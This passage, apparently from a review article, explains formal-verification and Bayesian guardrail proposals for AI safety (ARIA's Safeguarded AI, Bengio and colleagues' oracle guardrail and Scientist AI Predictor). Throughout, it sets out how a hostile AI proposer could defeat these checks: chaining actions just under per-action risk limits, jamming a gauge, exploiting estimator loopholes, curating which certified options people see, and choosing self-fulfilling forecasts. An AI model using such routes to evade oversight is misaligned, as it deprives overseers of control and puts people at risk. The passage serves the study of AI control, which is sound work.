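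Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. She moved the £18m to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs (*Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, May 2026). Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22m.

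The new plan still relies on a small, trusted checker while AI agents do the searching. As the proofs grow, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to understand and audit carefully. The programme is therefore developing ways to show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the water tank, a useful tool might list everything the drain could affect and mark what the model leaves out.

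The planned database would also keep abandoned branches and dead ends from the search. Auditors could use these to see which alternatives the proposer tried before submitting one, which a finished proof doesn't show. However, a hostile proposer could keep its best alternatives out of the record, and its failed attempts would give it another way to influence the people who read them.

Ammann assumes that AI agents can make formal verification much more productive without anyone trusting them blindly. But the gain depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are, and Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The need for alignment is clearest when AI helps write the specification, because the checker can't detect a requirement missing from it.

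### A guardrail that uses many theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check for cases where nobody knows the right world model. The check uses many theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that an action will cause harm. Each theory has a prior weight, which Bayes' theorem updates according to how well the theory predicts the observations.

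The guardrail uses the most pessimistic of the plausible theories. Averaging the theories' estimates could be dangerous, because the true theory might have little weight, and using the most pessimistic theory of all would forbid almost everything. To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It rejects an action if the probability of harm under any kept theory exceeds a limit C.

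Suppose three theories disagree about how likely a schedule is to burst the pipe.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Kept if α = 0.2 | Kept if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe is sound | 0.6 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| The pipe is worn | 0.3 | 4% | Yes | Yes |
| The pipe is cracked | 0.1 | 50% | No | Yes |

If C is 5%, the schedule passes when α is 0.2, because the highest estimate kept is 4%. It fails when α is 0.05, because the estimate rises to 50%.

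The main theorem requires α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, where δ is the chance of failure that the designers will tolerate. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate kept is never below the true probability of harm for any action. The observations don't have to be independent.

This holds for all actions at once, so with probability at least 1 − δ, there is no action whose danger the guardrail underestimates, and a proposer can't defeat the guardrail by searching for one. The calculation with ε offers this protection only if ε is a limit for every action.

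The protection requires a lot of caution. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in 1,000 and the designers want δ to be 1%, α must be below 0.00001, so even very implausible theories can block an action. The theorem also applies only if the true theory is among those considered, so it doesn't apply if every theory omits the pipe.

#### What the experiment found

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game. An agent has up to 25 turns, and on each turn it chooses one of ten options with random rewards. A reward above a fixed limit causes an explosion that ends the episode, so seeking high rewards conflicts with staying safe. The agent knows some features of each option but not which of 1,024 possible rules connects those features to the average reward. It chooses at random among the options the guardrail permits, favouring those with higher expected rewards.

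Over 10,000 episodes at each setting, the results depended strongly on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. It rejected almost every option when α was near 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages the theories.

For comparison, the researchers also gave one guardrail the true rule. It still allowed many explosions when C was 0.1, because C limits the risk of each action separately. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A hostile proposer could keep choosing actions just below the limit, so designers would have to set C based on the risk of the whole sequence.

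The researchers also examined options whose true probability of harm was 50%. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of these options, although it overestimated the danger of many safer ones. Good average accuracy would therefore be misleading if the proposer preferred dangerous options. With 1,024 equally weighted rules, the theorem applies only when α is below δ/1,024, which is at the very cautious end of the range.

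#### Tampering and loopholes

The guardrail can sometimes handle an ambiguous definition of harm. Suppose it learns about harm from the tank's overflow records. One theory counts any overflow as harm, while another counts only overflows that the gauge records. As long as the gauge works, both theories fit the observations equally well, and a small enough α keeps both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the gauge as harm, the guardrail can reject a plan to jam the gauge before anyone has done so. After a successful jamming, the records would fit the second theory better, and the guardrail might stop rejecting such plans.

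Exact calculation is too slow, so in practice a neural network would have to estimate the theories' weights and predictions. The theorem doesn't cover the network's errors. Bengio and colleagues call it an open problem to ensure that an agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the guardrail work and proposes Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety argument for Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor.

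Developers would train the Predictor to estimate probabilities from a fixed dataset. They would never reward it for what happened after somebody used its predictions, so training would not directly favour predictions that steer events. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, would control how the predictions were used. It would query the Predictor for the probability that a proposed answer or action would cause harm.

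The guardrail calculates how much acting raises the log-odds of harm compared with abstaining. For example, if the probability of harm is 1% when the system abstains and 2% when it acts, the increase is ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99), or about 0.70. If the increase exceeds a set threshold, the system withholds its output and can switch to a safe fallback.

The main result is that the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most R × K. A Predictor is dangerous if it would make serious harm too likely even behind the guardrail. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and K is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and K were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated underestimates,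 or very large ones, and that K is small because training doesn't reward consequences.

An untrusted proposer could supply the coordination that an honest Predictor's mistakes lack. It could search for harmful plans whose danger the Predictor happens to underestimate, and choose those that work well together. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes, adversarial queries, and the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

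### Who picks among the policies that pass

All of these proposals explain how to reject a dangerous policy or action. They are less specific about what happens when several pass.

| Proposal | Who picks | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues, guaranteed safe AI | Not stated | None beyond passing |
| Dalrymple, first thesis | The training process, with people deciding whether to deploy the result | High performance in typical situations |
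| Ammann, version 2.0 | AI agents search for candidates, and people steer and audit them | Performance specifications for some controllers, but no general rule |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 guardrail | The agent | Expected reward in the experiment, but no rule for other agents |
| Bengio and colleagues, Scientist AI | The scaffold | Explicit criteria that people can audit, mainly safety |

Dalrymple and colleagues define a system as guaranteed safe if the verifier's assessment of its policy falls within a permissible set. They give no rule for choosing among the policies that qualify. Unless the specification requires a water controller to supply the town, a controller that supplies nobody qualifies as well as one that supplies the town safely. Some of their examples include usefulness in the specification, such as a household robot that must clean rooms and fetch things. This sets a minimum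 level of usefulness, but the proposer can still offer the least useful policy that meets it.

The first Safeguarded AI thesis has a clearer criterion, performance in typical situations, but this doesn't determine what a policy does in unusual ones. Two controllers could perform equally well on ordinary days and differ completely in a drought. If both stay within the safety limits, the criterion doesn't favour either, and a hostile proposer could choose the one it prefers. Dalrymple also wanted affected groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, and suggested bargaining methods for balancing several objectives. These methods could rank the two controllers only if somebody included droughts among the cases to compare.

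In version 2.0, some applications would give people certified recommendations rather than control a system directly. The person makes the final choice, but the AI decides which certified options to offer. If a planner could certify 50 ways to run the electricity grid and shows the operator three, it has ruled out the other 47 before the operator chooses.

Scientist AI has an explicit rule for choosing between forecasts when each would come true if published. Suppose that publishing a forecast of a water shortage would make people hoard water and cause one, while publishing a forecast of normal supply would keep the supply normal. Under the 2026 design, the scaffold uses audited criteria to choose between them and can pick the safer one, here normal supply. If an untrusted proposer made that choice instead, it could cause the shortage without making a false prediction.
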